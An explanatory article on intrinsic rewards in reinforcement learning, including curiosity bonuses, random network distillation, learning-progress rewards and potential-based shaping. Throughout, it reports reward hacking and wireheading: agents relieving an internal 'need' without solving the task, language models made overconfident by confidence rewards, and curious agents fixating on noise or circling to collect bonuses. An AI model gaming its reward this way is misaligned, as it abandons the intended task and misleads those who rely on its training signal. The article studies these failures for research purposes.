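# Intrinsic reward in machine learning, and the risks of treating activation as reward

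## What reward, intrinsic reward and activation mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. In most applications the reward measures something outside the program, such as the score in a game or whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Since the early 1990s researchers have also trained programs on intrinsic rewards, which a program computes from its own states, such as how far an observation departs from its predictions or how much probability it assigns to its own answer. A stronger idea, with roots in neuron models of the 1970s, is that activity in a network or a brain is itself reward. Intrinsic rewards are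 easy to obtain and always available, but there is a risk because a learner can often raise them without getting better at anything.

### The reinforcement learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The learner knows only whether the battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to the charger. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The learner's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

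At first, the policy may choose actions at random. Suppose that a search finds two cans on average and that half of all low-battery searches end in a rescue. Searching on a low battery then gives an average reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, while recharging gives 0. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes searching on a low battery less likely and recharging more likely, without any built-in knowledge of what a battery is for.

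A language model goes through the same loop. Its policy is the network that assigns probabilities to possible next words, its actions are the words, and the reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete. If the answer earns a high reward, all the words that led to it become more likely, including any that were useless.

In this loop, reward is different from value, which is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. Going to the charger earns the robot no reward, but it is the right move because a charged robot can search safely, so the charger has a high value. Reward comes from outside the learner's decision rule, while value is the learner's own forecast and can be wrong.

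The reward prediction error equals the reward received, plus the future reward the learner now expects, minus the reward it expected before. Suppose the robot expects to find 10 cans over the rest of the day. It searches, finds 3, and now expects 8 more. The error is 3 + 8 − 10 = +1. If it had found only one can and still expected 8 more, the error would have been −1, even though one can is a positive reward. Many learning algorithms use this error, rather than the raw reward, to adjust themselves. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* defines the error more simply, as received reward minus predicted reward. The two definitions are equivalent when no further reward is expected.

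Reward, intrinsic reward and activation are all distinct from pleasure, so a high reward in a machine is no sign that anything feels good. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the standard theory contains no "feeling" of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and that the mathematics does not need one. In people, the link between reward and pleasure has to be found by experiment. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a gambling task in which Rutledge and colleagues could predict players' happiness ratings from the size and sign of their prediction errors. At least in that task, happiness followed the gap between winnings and expectations rather than winnings alone. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, accounts of the brain chemical dopamine have similarly moved from "pleasure" towards prediction error.

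### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other reward. Psychologists came to call such behaviour intrinsically motivated, meaning that the animal or person does it for its own sake. They were describing the purpose of the behaviour, but engineers who borrowed the word often meant that the reward originates inside the learner.

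Oudeyer and Kaplan write in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* that "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal." They imagine a child who does homework carefully. If the child fears punishment from the parents, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child believes that the work will lead to a dream job years later, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the work is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the problems. Hunger is also internal, since it arises in the body, but Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) class it as extrinsic in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. The survey *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) calls the term "intrinsic motivations" misleading and keeps it only because of tradition; the alternative would have been "epistemic motivations".

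Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a test for intrinsic reward that does not refer to purpose, because purpose is hard to identify in a machine. Under their test, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever they mean. A reward for finding surprising situations is intrinsic because surprise is a mismatch between prediction and observation, whatever the subject. A reward for keeping the energy level up is not intrinsic, because the designer must know which sensor measures energy.

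Recent work on language models mostly classifies rewards by origin. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call a reward intrinsic when the model alone generates it, for instance from its confidence or from agreement among its answers. A reward that needs no human labels can still be external. Rewarding a model for predicting the next word of an existing text requires no annotator, but He and colleagues rightly count that reward as external because the text comes from outside the model. Other definitions combine origin with purpose. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes extrinsic reward as coming from external sources and relating directly to the task. This makes a confidence reward for solving mathematics problems hard to classify, because it comes from the model but serves the task.

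Origin is the more useful criterion for machines, because anyone can check what goes into the reward formula. By this criterion, a reward is intrinsic if the learner's own states or outputs determine it, and external if it depends on something beyond them, such as a game score, a checked answer or a human rating.

### Where the learner ends

Even the criterion of origin requires a careful definition of "inside". The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, agent and environment, with reward passing from the environment to the agent. Barto argues that it is a misreading to conclude from this diagram that all reward is external and that the agent box stands for the whole animal or robot.

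Barto distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events such as food, from reward signals, which the animal's own nervous system produces to mark them as good. Most of the machine-learning literature uses "reward" to mean the signal. The part that converts states into reward signals, which Barto calls the critic, is inside the body, as are hormone levels, thirst and memories. Barto therefore separates the external environment, which is everything beyond the skin, from the internal environment, which is all of the body and nervous system except the learner. The learner is only the component that handles reward-based learning, so every reward signal comes from the internal environment. A pat on the head may trigger a reward signal, as may water when the animal is thirsty, or a memory without any outside event.

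The skin therefore cannot separate extrinsic from intrinsic reward. Barto doubts that anything separates them cleanly and proposes a continuum based on evolution. Eating affects survival and reproduction directly, while play and exploration affect them through a longer and less certain chain of effects. In simulations, Singh, Lewis and Barto scored reward functions by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across many environments. Reward functions that also rewarded generally useful behaviour could score higher than those that rewarded only meeting basic needs. This suggests that internal rewards in animals stay tied to something real because selection over many generations discards reward systems that lose that tie. Designers of artificial intrinsic rewards have no such history of selection to rely on.

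*Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the boundary between the learner and its environment according to control. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, including a robot's own motors, belongs to the environment. The computation of reward always belongs to the environment too, because it defines the task. A scale that weighs the cans in the robot's bin easily satisfies this rule, but an intrinsic reward satisfies it only in part. Barto explicitly allows the learner's current policy, value estimates and model of the world to influence the reward, which makes many interesting reward functions possible. But training changes the policy, so if the reward is computed from numbers the policy supplies, training also changes what the reward formula measures, even though the formula itself stays fixed.

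### Why look for a substitute

External reward may simply be too rare. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies, mostly fails when rewards are scattered thinly, as Aubret and colleagues note. Put the only can in the building behind two closed doors. A robot that acts at random almost never reaches it, nearly every attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has no grounds for preferring one attempt to another. A small reward for entering unfamiliar rooms would create differences to learn from. The common recipe is a weighted sum,

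r = α·r_int + β·r_ext,

where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext the external one, and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

Cost is another reason. Recent language models reason well largely because they were trained on problems with known answers, where a program can check the result. He et al. argue that people cannot keep supplying these answers at the scale needed because the labour is too expensive. They add that as models reach or pass human expertise in a field, reliable answers become harder to get regardless of budget.

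When external reward is sparse but available, intrinsic reward supplements it, and the external reward still provides some check on what the learner learns. When nobody can check the answer, β is zero, so the learner trains on intrinsic reward alone and nothing corrects any mismatch between that reward and correctness.

### Three claims about activation

Activation is how strongly a unit in a network responds, or how strongly the network's activity points in a particular direction. In a brain, it is how much a neuron is excited or fires. Suppose the can robot's vision network has a unit that responds strongly when a can is in view, and someone proposes using that unit's activation as the reward. The proposal could rest on any of three claims.

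The identity claim is that activation is reward and does not stand for anything else. By this standard, a robot that stares at one can all day, with the unit at its maximum, is a complete success. Klopf's theory that neurons seek excitation is an identity claim of this kind. One cannot object that the signal has drifted away from what it represents, because it represents nothing else. One can only ask whether brains or networks learn by treating activation as reward, and whether anybody should want a machine that does.

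The carrier claim is that activation carries a reward signal. For example, the scale in the robot's bin might count the cans and send the count to the learning algorithm through this unit. The unit's activation would then matter because the unit connects the scale to the learning algorithm. To support the claim, an experimenter would have to show that changing the activation changes what the system learns, and would also have to work out how the activation represents reward. More activity need not mean more reward. Dopamine neurons, for instance, seem to carry a signal for prediction error, which can fall while reward is still arriving. The signal can also be false. If a stray current raises the count while the bin is empty, the learning algorithm will reinforce whatever the robot was doing at the time.

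The most modest claim is that activation is evidence of something worth rewarding, as the reading on a fuel gauge is evidence of fuel. The unit may have had no part in reward until a designer decided to use it. That decision rests only on a correlation in the scenes the designer examined, where the unit responded when a can was there. A poster of a can might also activate it. This hardly matters before training, because the robot has no particular tendency to look at posters. Once high activation earns reward, the learning algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour produces it, so the correlation has to hold in situations the designer never examined. Otherwise, the robot could learn to produce high activation when no can is there.

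These claims are easy to confuse. If a neuron fires more when an animal receives juice, that is consistent with all of them, and also with the neuron merely registering sweetness. A finding that some direction in a language model's activity predicts correct answers supports the evidence claim, but it does not show that the model's training ever used that direction as reward, let alone that the activity is good in itself.

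### Proxies, reward hacking and wireheading

A proxy is a signal that somebody uses in place of what they want. Almost every reward is a proxy to some degree. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, as a proxy for winning, might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

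Wireheading is reward hacking by acting on the reward signal or its measurement instead of on the task. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, describes it as something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that records how satisfied the agent is. The name comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes; some pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a recent artificial case. Its agents had a "need" signal that they could relieve without solving the task, and they ended their episodes with the need relieved and the task undone. Solving the task would have earned the most reward at every setting the researchers checked, so the agents were not maximising the reward they were trained on. Agents with the signal did worse than agents without it, and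 a modest penalty for relieving the need restored the task behaviour.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates wireheading from other reward hacking because the two need different remedies. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function works as built, but its designers chose the wrong quantity to measure, so the remedy is a better specification. Wireheading occurs when the agent interferes with the measurement, and the remedy is a design in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

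Intrinsic rewards fit this division badly. For example, a language model rewarded for confidence might become more certain of every answer, right or wrong. This is ordinary reward hacking, since the formula still measures confidence accurately. But confidence is a property of the learner, and training has raised it directly, which resembles tampering with the measurement. The model can't be kept away from its reward signal to prevent this, because the reward consists of the model's own probabilities.

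## Rewarding surprise and novelty

The best-known intrinsic rewards are given when a learner encounters something it failed to predict. The learner may have something to learn where its predictions are wrong, so a policy that seeks out its own model's errors should explore. Researchers call this reward curiosity, although it measures only prediction error.

### Paying for prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a widely used version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, for video games in which the ordinary reward almost never arrives. It repeats the same cycle at every step. An encoder network turns the current screen s_t into a list of numbers, the features φ(s_t), and the policy picks an action a_t. A second network, the forward model, takes the features and the action and predicts the features of the next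 screen. The game then produces the real next screen, the encoder processes that as well, and the reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

r_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction, φ is the encoder's actual output, and η is a scaling factor. Finally, the forward model trains on the transition it just mispredicted.

Suppose the office robot's encoder uses only two features, and the robot opens a door for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9), but the new room is encoded as (0.8, 0.1). The squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so with η = 1 the robot earns 0.5. After several visits the model predicts (0.7, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.02, and opening the door earns 0.01. Apart from the factor η, the reward equals the forward model's training loss, which the policy learns to raise while the forward model learns to lower it.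 This opposition is the only safeguard in the design. Once the forward model has learned to predict a room, the room stops yielding reward and the policy has to look for it elsewhere.

A more general form of the reward is −log p, where p is the probability that the forward model assigned to what happened. It reduces to a squared error if the predictions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance. By contrast, confidence rewards for language models are higher for outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

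### What the features filter out

The encoder matters because it determines which prediction errors earn reward. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the forward model has to predict raw pixels, it will get the leaves wrong every time, and the agent can collect reward forever by watching them. The researchers therefore sort everything that can change the agent's view into things it controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it does not control and that do not affect it (such as the leaves). Good features should keep the first two and leave out the third.

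Pathak and colleagues get such features by training the encoder on a different task, called inverse dynamics, in which a network predicts which action the agent took between two successive screens from the features of those screens. The position of a leaf doesn't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. But the position of another driver's car may not help either. Inverse dynamics reliably keeps only what the agent's own actions affect, which is less than they wanted the features to include.

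| Features | What they keep | What they filter out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Everything | Nothing | Small irrelevant details can dominate the error |
| Random network, never trained | Whatever the network happens to preserve | Whatever it happens to lose | May lose something important |
| Autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild the image | A summary of the whole image | Some fine detail | Can keep noise, and the features shift during training |
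| Inverse dynamics | What reveals the agent's own action | Changes unrelated to the action | Can miss things the agent does not control, and the features shift during training |

Pathak and colleagues tested the filter in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, one without curiosity scored 0% and one with inverse-dynamics features scored 100%. The researchers then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The inverse-dynamics agent still scored 100%, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, which had managed the maze without noise, did much worse. When agents started 350 steps away, only the inverse-dynamics agent ever succeeded. It did so in 66% of runs, but that percentage is rough because each method had only three runs.

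They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, but it could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. When they moved the agent to the third level and continued training on curiosity alone, its average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated.

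### Random network distillation

Prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four possible causes. The predictor may have seen few similar examples, which is a sign of novelty. The other three causes are that the outcome is random, that the predictor lacks the information or capacity to get it right, and that training failed to find a good predictor.

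Their method keeps the first source and removes the next two by changing the question. The predictor no longer forecasts what will happen. It looks at an observation x and tries to reproduce the output of a second network f, which has random parameters that never change. The reward is

r(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

where f̂ is the predictor and θ its parameters. The answer is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same image, so chance plays no part in it, and a predictor of the right design is capable of computing it. The error should therefore be large only for images unlike those in the training data. Nothing in the formula filters the image by relevance. An unfamiliar pattern on the wallpaper counts as much as an unfamiliar room, provided the random network responds to it.

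If the predictor learned to copy the random network on every possible image, no image would count as new. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on unseen examples of that digit fell steadily as the number rose. This showed that the predictor was learning about the images it saw rather than copying the network on every image.

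The standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level without access to the score. On *Pitfall!*, however, the agent with the bonus never found a positive reward, and on *Private Eye* it scored 8,666, compared with 69,571 for an average human.

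Burda and colleagues observed that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. These moments are hard to survive, so they were rare in the agent's experience and earned a large bonus. The agent also rarely finished the level, which has six doors but only four keys. Each door uses up a key and two doors guard the last room, so the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and forgo the points for opening them. The bonus was too weak to outweigh those points, and Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could not handle this kind of long-range planning.

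### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) examined how far curiosity can go with no external reward. The researchers trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two physics simulations, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. They used the games' own scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards.

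They also hid the signal that an episode has ended, so death was just a move to another screen. Earlier work had neglected this precaution. An agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive will do well at *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, because staying alive is most of the game. If the agents had received the signal, it would have accounted for some of their scores.

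Most of the scores went up during training, even though the agents were not rewarded for scoring points. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. According to an appendix, they were ahead for most of training in 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. Random action is a weak baseline, and these percentages do not show how large the agents' lead was.

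Random features did surprisingly well. Learned features beat them in only 55% of the Atari games, and pixels did badly everywhere. Random features work because the network that produces them never changes, which gives the forward model a fixed target, and because Atari screens are simple enough for random features to preserve what matters. Learned features transferred better to new levels when Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and moved them to others. Both kinds of features helped on a level with the same daytime colours, but only the learned features helped on a night-time level. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curiosity-driven agent reached 11 different levels.

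Curiosity matched the score so often mostly because of how the games work. Dying sends the player back to the start, where the agent has been many times and the forward model makes few errors, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to stay alive. In *Breakout*, knocking out a brick earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players towards new things, and that the score tends to reward the same progress.

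Surprise and success did not go together in games without this structure. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random ones. In *Pong*, the episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. Because the link between surprise and success depends on the game designer's taste, it can't be expected in an office building or a laboratory.

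### The noisy television

For example, a robot rewarded by its forward model's squared prediction error might be able to flip a coin or press a switch that always turns on a light. The model learns that the coin lands heads half the time and predicts 0.5. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for heads and (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for tails. No other prediction has a lower average error, so the reward stays at 0.25 per flip, and a thousand flips give a total reward of 250. For the switch, the model also starts by predicting 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The error falls to 0.01 when the model predicts 0.9, to 0.0001 when it predicts 0.99, and then towards zero. A policy that maximises reward will eventually leave the switch and flip the coin.

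The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television showing static and never leaves it. With the reward −log p, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin gives an average of about 0.69 per flip. A television that jumps at random among 30 equally likely channels gives about 3.4 per press, so the agent will prefer the television to the coin.

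In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms with a reward of +1 in the last one. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents learned to reach the goal after much longer training. The inverse-dynamics filter had dealt with white noise in the Doom maze because the agent's actions didn't affect the noise. In the television maze, a change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so training the encoder to identify actions encourages it to represent the screen.

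This can happen even without a television in the environment. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, Burda and colleagues also rewarded an agent for its errors in predicting the next screen. It scored 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through.

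A curiosity reward can also draw an agent to outcomes that are unpredictable to it but not random. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) tested the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in chains of small rooms where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Turning brings things into view that the previous image did not contain, so the forward model can never predict them, however long it trains. Turns are also among the easiest actions to identify from two successive images, so the inverse-dynamics features keep this information. The agent spent more of its time turning on the spot in longer chains. It did hardly better than an agent with no curiosity reward in six rooms, and slightly worse in two. The two-room result is a small example of how a bonus can change which policy is best.

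Two experiments tested how noise affects programs that choose their training material by prediction error. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) let a program choose from 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of pure noise. A program choosing at random would spend 25% of its training on noise, while one rewarded for prediction error spent 50%. Blad and colleagues let a program choose among groups of images in which up to 75% of the label information was random. Its overall loss, averaged over training, was 23% higher when it chose by prediction error than when it chose uniformly.

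### Paying for the fall in error

Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model made a mistake, expecting the model to improve and the controller to get "bored". *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that such a controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. To avoid this, it proposed rewarding the change in error instead, which is called learning progress. The switch in the example above yields a reward of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 while the model's prediction improves from 0.5 to 0.9, and about 0.01 more afterwards. The coin yields 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 from the start.

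In Schmidhuber's system, one module predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A second, the confidence module, learns how large the first module's error usually is in that situation. After each action both modules train on the result, and the reward is the amount by which the confidence module's estimate of the error has fallen. If the estimate has risen, the reward is negative. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the actions that reduce the expected error most.

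Schmidhuber reported a test in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Rewarding the agent for progress reduced its error on the deterministic part up to ten times faster than random exploration did. The test made no other comparison, so it did not show that rewarding progress works better than rewarding error. Schmidhuber (2010) keeps the principle and lists four ingredients of a curious agent: a model of the world, an algorithm that improves it, a reward that measures the improvement, and a separate learner that turns the reward into behaviour.

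For a long time, the obstacle to rewarding learning progress was measuring it. The direct method is to keep an old copy of the model, run both versions on every observation and subtract one prediction error from the other. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible method was known, and a year later Burda and colleagues gave the same reason for choosing random network distillation.

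### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the old copy of the model with a small network that remembers only how wrong the old model was. They call the method Learning Progress Monitoring. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o_t and action a_t. The error model g predicts how large the error of the previous version of f would have been in the same situation. The reward is the difference,

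r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − log MSE_t

where MSE_t is the mean squared error that f has just made, and g also works in logarithms.

At each step the agent acts, records the transition in one store and the logarithm of the error in another, and receives the reward, which stays at zero until the second store is full. After every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the recorded transitions and the error model, g, trains on the recorded errors. Those errors all predate this round of training, so g stays one version behind the dynamics model. If g predicts an error of 0.4 at a doorway and the updated dynamics model makes an error of 0.1, the reward is log 0.4 − log 0.1 ≈ 1.39. In front of a television, the error is about as large as g predicts, so the reward averages roughly zero.

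Because the reward uses logarithms, halving an error always gives a reward of 0.69, whether the error falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. In principle, an agent could earn a lot of reward by refining predictions that were already accurate enough, a consequence that Hou and colleagues do not discuss at length.

Their theory connects the reward to information gain, a measure of how much the data justify changing the model of the world. Under certain assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, the reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero when the model has learned nothing. They use an average error because they prove that comparing the new model with a single old one could give a negative reward even when the model had learned something. They describe the reward as rising steadily with information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee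 this, because a less informative transition could still earn more than a more informative one.

Hou and colleagues tested the method in environments of increasing difficulty, with and without noise:

- With handwritten digits, one image always led to the same successor and another led to a random one. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that tries to estimate and subtract the noise took about 400, and a method that rewards dissimilarity to earlier images went on preferring the random transition.
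- In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced random photographs. Both were the best results of any method. Without noise, the dissimilarity method was slightly ahead.
- In a simulated car on a hill, one extra control replaced the observation with random numbers. The agent's coverage of the possible states fell from 76.5% to 67.0%. With inverse-dynamics curiosity it fell from 90.9% to 12.8%.
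- On Atari games the method came first in four of six comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score within 20 million steps, where random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

The car is the most informative case because it shows the drawback of Learning Progress Monitoring. Without noise, four of the six rival methods covered more ground, the best of them 91.2%. The car also shows that random network distillation only partly resists noise, since its coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Its fixed target removes randomness from what the method has to predict, but random observations can still supply endless unfamiliar inputs. The results come from five runs per method and vary a lot between runs, so Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the second-best method under noise (61.0%) is not secure, though the collapse of inverse-dynamics curiosity is clear.

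### What progress rewards miss

Learning Progress Monitoring needs a second network, which has its own training problems. Hou and colleagues consider the extra computation modest, and it is probably the lesser concern. Blad and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a fall in error is only an indirect sign of learning. Neural networks sometimes show no improvement for a long time and then improve abruptly, and their error can rise for a while before it falls. A progress reward would be zero during the plateau and negative during the rise, so it would drive the agent away just as the model was making progress.

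Their alternative bases the reward on how each observation pushes the network's parameters. Most training algorithms already keep a running average of recent pushes, called momentum. Pushes from noise vary in direction and mostly cancel out of the average, while those from a real regularity keep pointing the same way. Blad and colleagues multiply the push from a new observation by the momentum, parameter by parameter, and reward the total size of the rescaled products. When they replaced prediction error with this reward in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the agent solved the six-room chain. In their simpler image experiments, the method resisted noise but learned no faster than uniform sampling. They did not test it on a plateau, the case that motivated it.

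Neither reward depends on whether what the robot learns is useful. If the television in the break room plays the same long film every day, the robot can earn reward for progress by memorising the film scene by scene instead of collecting cans.

Mittal and Gupta give conditions under which a learner cannot fake progress. The test data is fixed and sealed, so the learner cannot choose, alter or inspect it, and the reward is the fall in the model's average loss on the whole data source from which the test comes. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2, back up to 1.6 and then down to 1.1, the rewards are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 0.9, the difference between the first loss and the last. The intermediate losses cancel, so no sequence of actions can produce more total reward than the model's actual improvement. Noise can produce reward only until the model has learned its average behaviour, because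 the loss cannot fall below the entropy.

Each condition matters. If the designer drops the negative rewards, the same history yields 1.3 instead of 0.9, and a learner could collect reward indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same thing. If the learner is scored on data it selects itself, there is no fixed loss whose changes can be added up, and in Mittal and Gupta's experiments the apparent progress was about 40 times the real progress. A small test set also fails if the model can memorise it. With 24 test items, the reward showed an improvement of 2.39 while the loss on fresh data got worse by 1.50.

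Schmidhuber's system and Learning Progress Monitoring both keep the negative rewards, but they measure progress on whatever the agent visits, so the guarantee does not cover them. Sealing the test data makes the guarantee apply, but it also makes the reward partly external. The gain in the puzzle experiment was small. The program rewarded for sealed progress reached an accuracy of 0.387, compared with 0.376 for choosing puzzles uniformly and 0.391 for a program that knew in advance which puzzles were noise. Avoiding noise was not enough to ensure high accuracy. The program rewarded by inverse-dynamics curiosity spent 18% of its time on noise, the least under any intrinsic reward, but reached only 0.347.

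### Rewards for control

Some intrinsic rewards are based on control instead of surprise. Burda and colleagues describe empowerment as a measure of how much control an agent has over its state. It is high where different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, so a robot in a corridor with four open doors has more of it than a robot in a locked cupboard. A television that changes channels at random adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine the picture. Skill discovery trains several behaviours at once and rewards each for being easy to tell apart from the others. An agent may learn to walk, jump or roll this way without being given a task, but it may also learn to spin on the spot at three different speeds, because those behaviours are just as easy to tell apart.

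## When a bonus changes the goal

When a designer adds an intrinsic reward to an external one, the learning algorithm works only with the total. Barto notes that learning processes do not distinguish between the two kinds of reward. The policy with the highest total may therefore earn little or no external reward, in which case an algorithm that is better at maximizing the total does worse on the external task.

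### A small reward collected forever

Suppose that the office robot earns 1 for emptying its bin at the recycling point, which ends the episode, and a bonus of 0.1 for every step it spends moving. The discount is 0.99, so a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. A robot that circles the corridor forever collects

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

Emptying the bin is worth only 1 and stops the bonus, so the best policy under the combined reward is to circle and never empty the bin. To reverse this, the designer would have to cut the bonus to about 0.01 a step. With a discount of 0.999, circling would be worth 100, and the bonus would have to be cut to about 0.001 a step. The more weight a learner gives to the future, the smaller the bonus has to be to do no harm.

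The best-known case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal, with extra reward for moving towards the goal. According to Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent could collect unlimited reward by riding in small circles without ever arriving. Circling yields a net gain whenever the reward for riding towards the goal exceeds any penalty for riding away from it.

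Even a bonus that fades, as curiosity bonuses usually do, can change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues used a small grid world called DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. They added a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square within an episode. With α = 0.025 and a discount of 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. If it stays on its square, it receives a bonus of 0.0125 for the second visit, 0.0083 for the third and 0.0063 for the fourth. The bonus doesn't fall to 0.005 until the fifth visit, so the best policy under the combined reward waits at least three steps beside the goal.

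### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose the charger has a potential of 0, the corridor 0.5 and the recycling point 1. With γ = 0.99, moving from the charger to the corridor earns 0.495, going on to the recycling point earns 0.49, and returning to the charger earns −1. After discounting the second and third amounts for delay, the total is 0.495 + 0.4851 − 0.9801 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the loop.

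The same cancellation happens on any path. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. If turning left was worth 5 and turning right 4 in a room with a potential of 3, the bonuses lower those values to 2 and 1, so turning left is still better.

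If the task ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, so the robot could gain by finishing somewhere with a high potential. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017).

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They suggested the best achievable value of each state as the ideal potential. Counting reward and bonus together, the best action in every state would then earn zero on average and every other action would earn less, so the learner would not have to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little need for training, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

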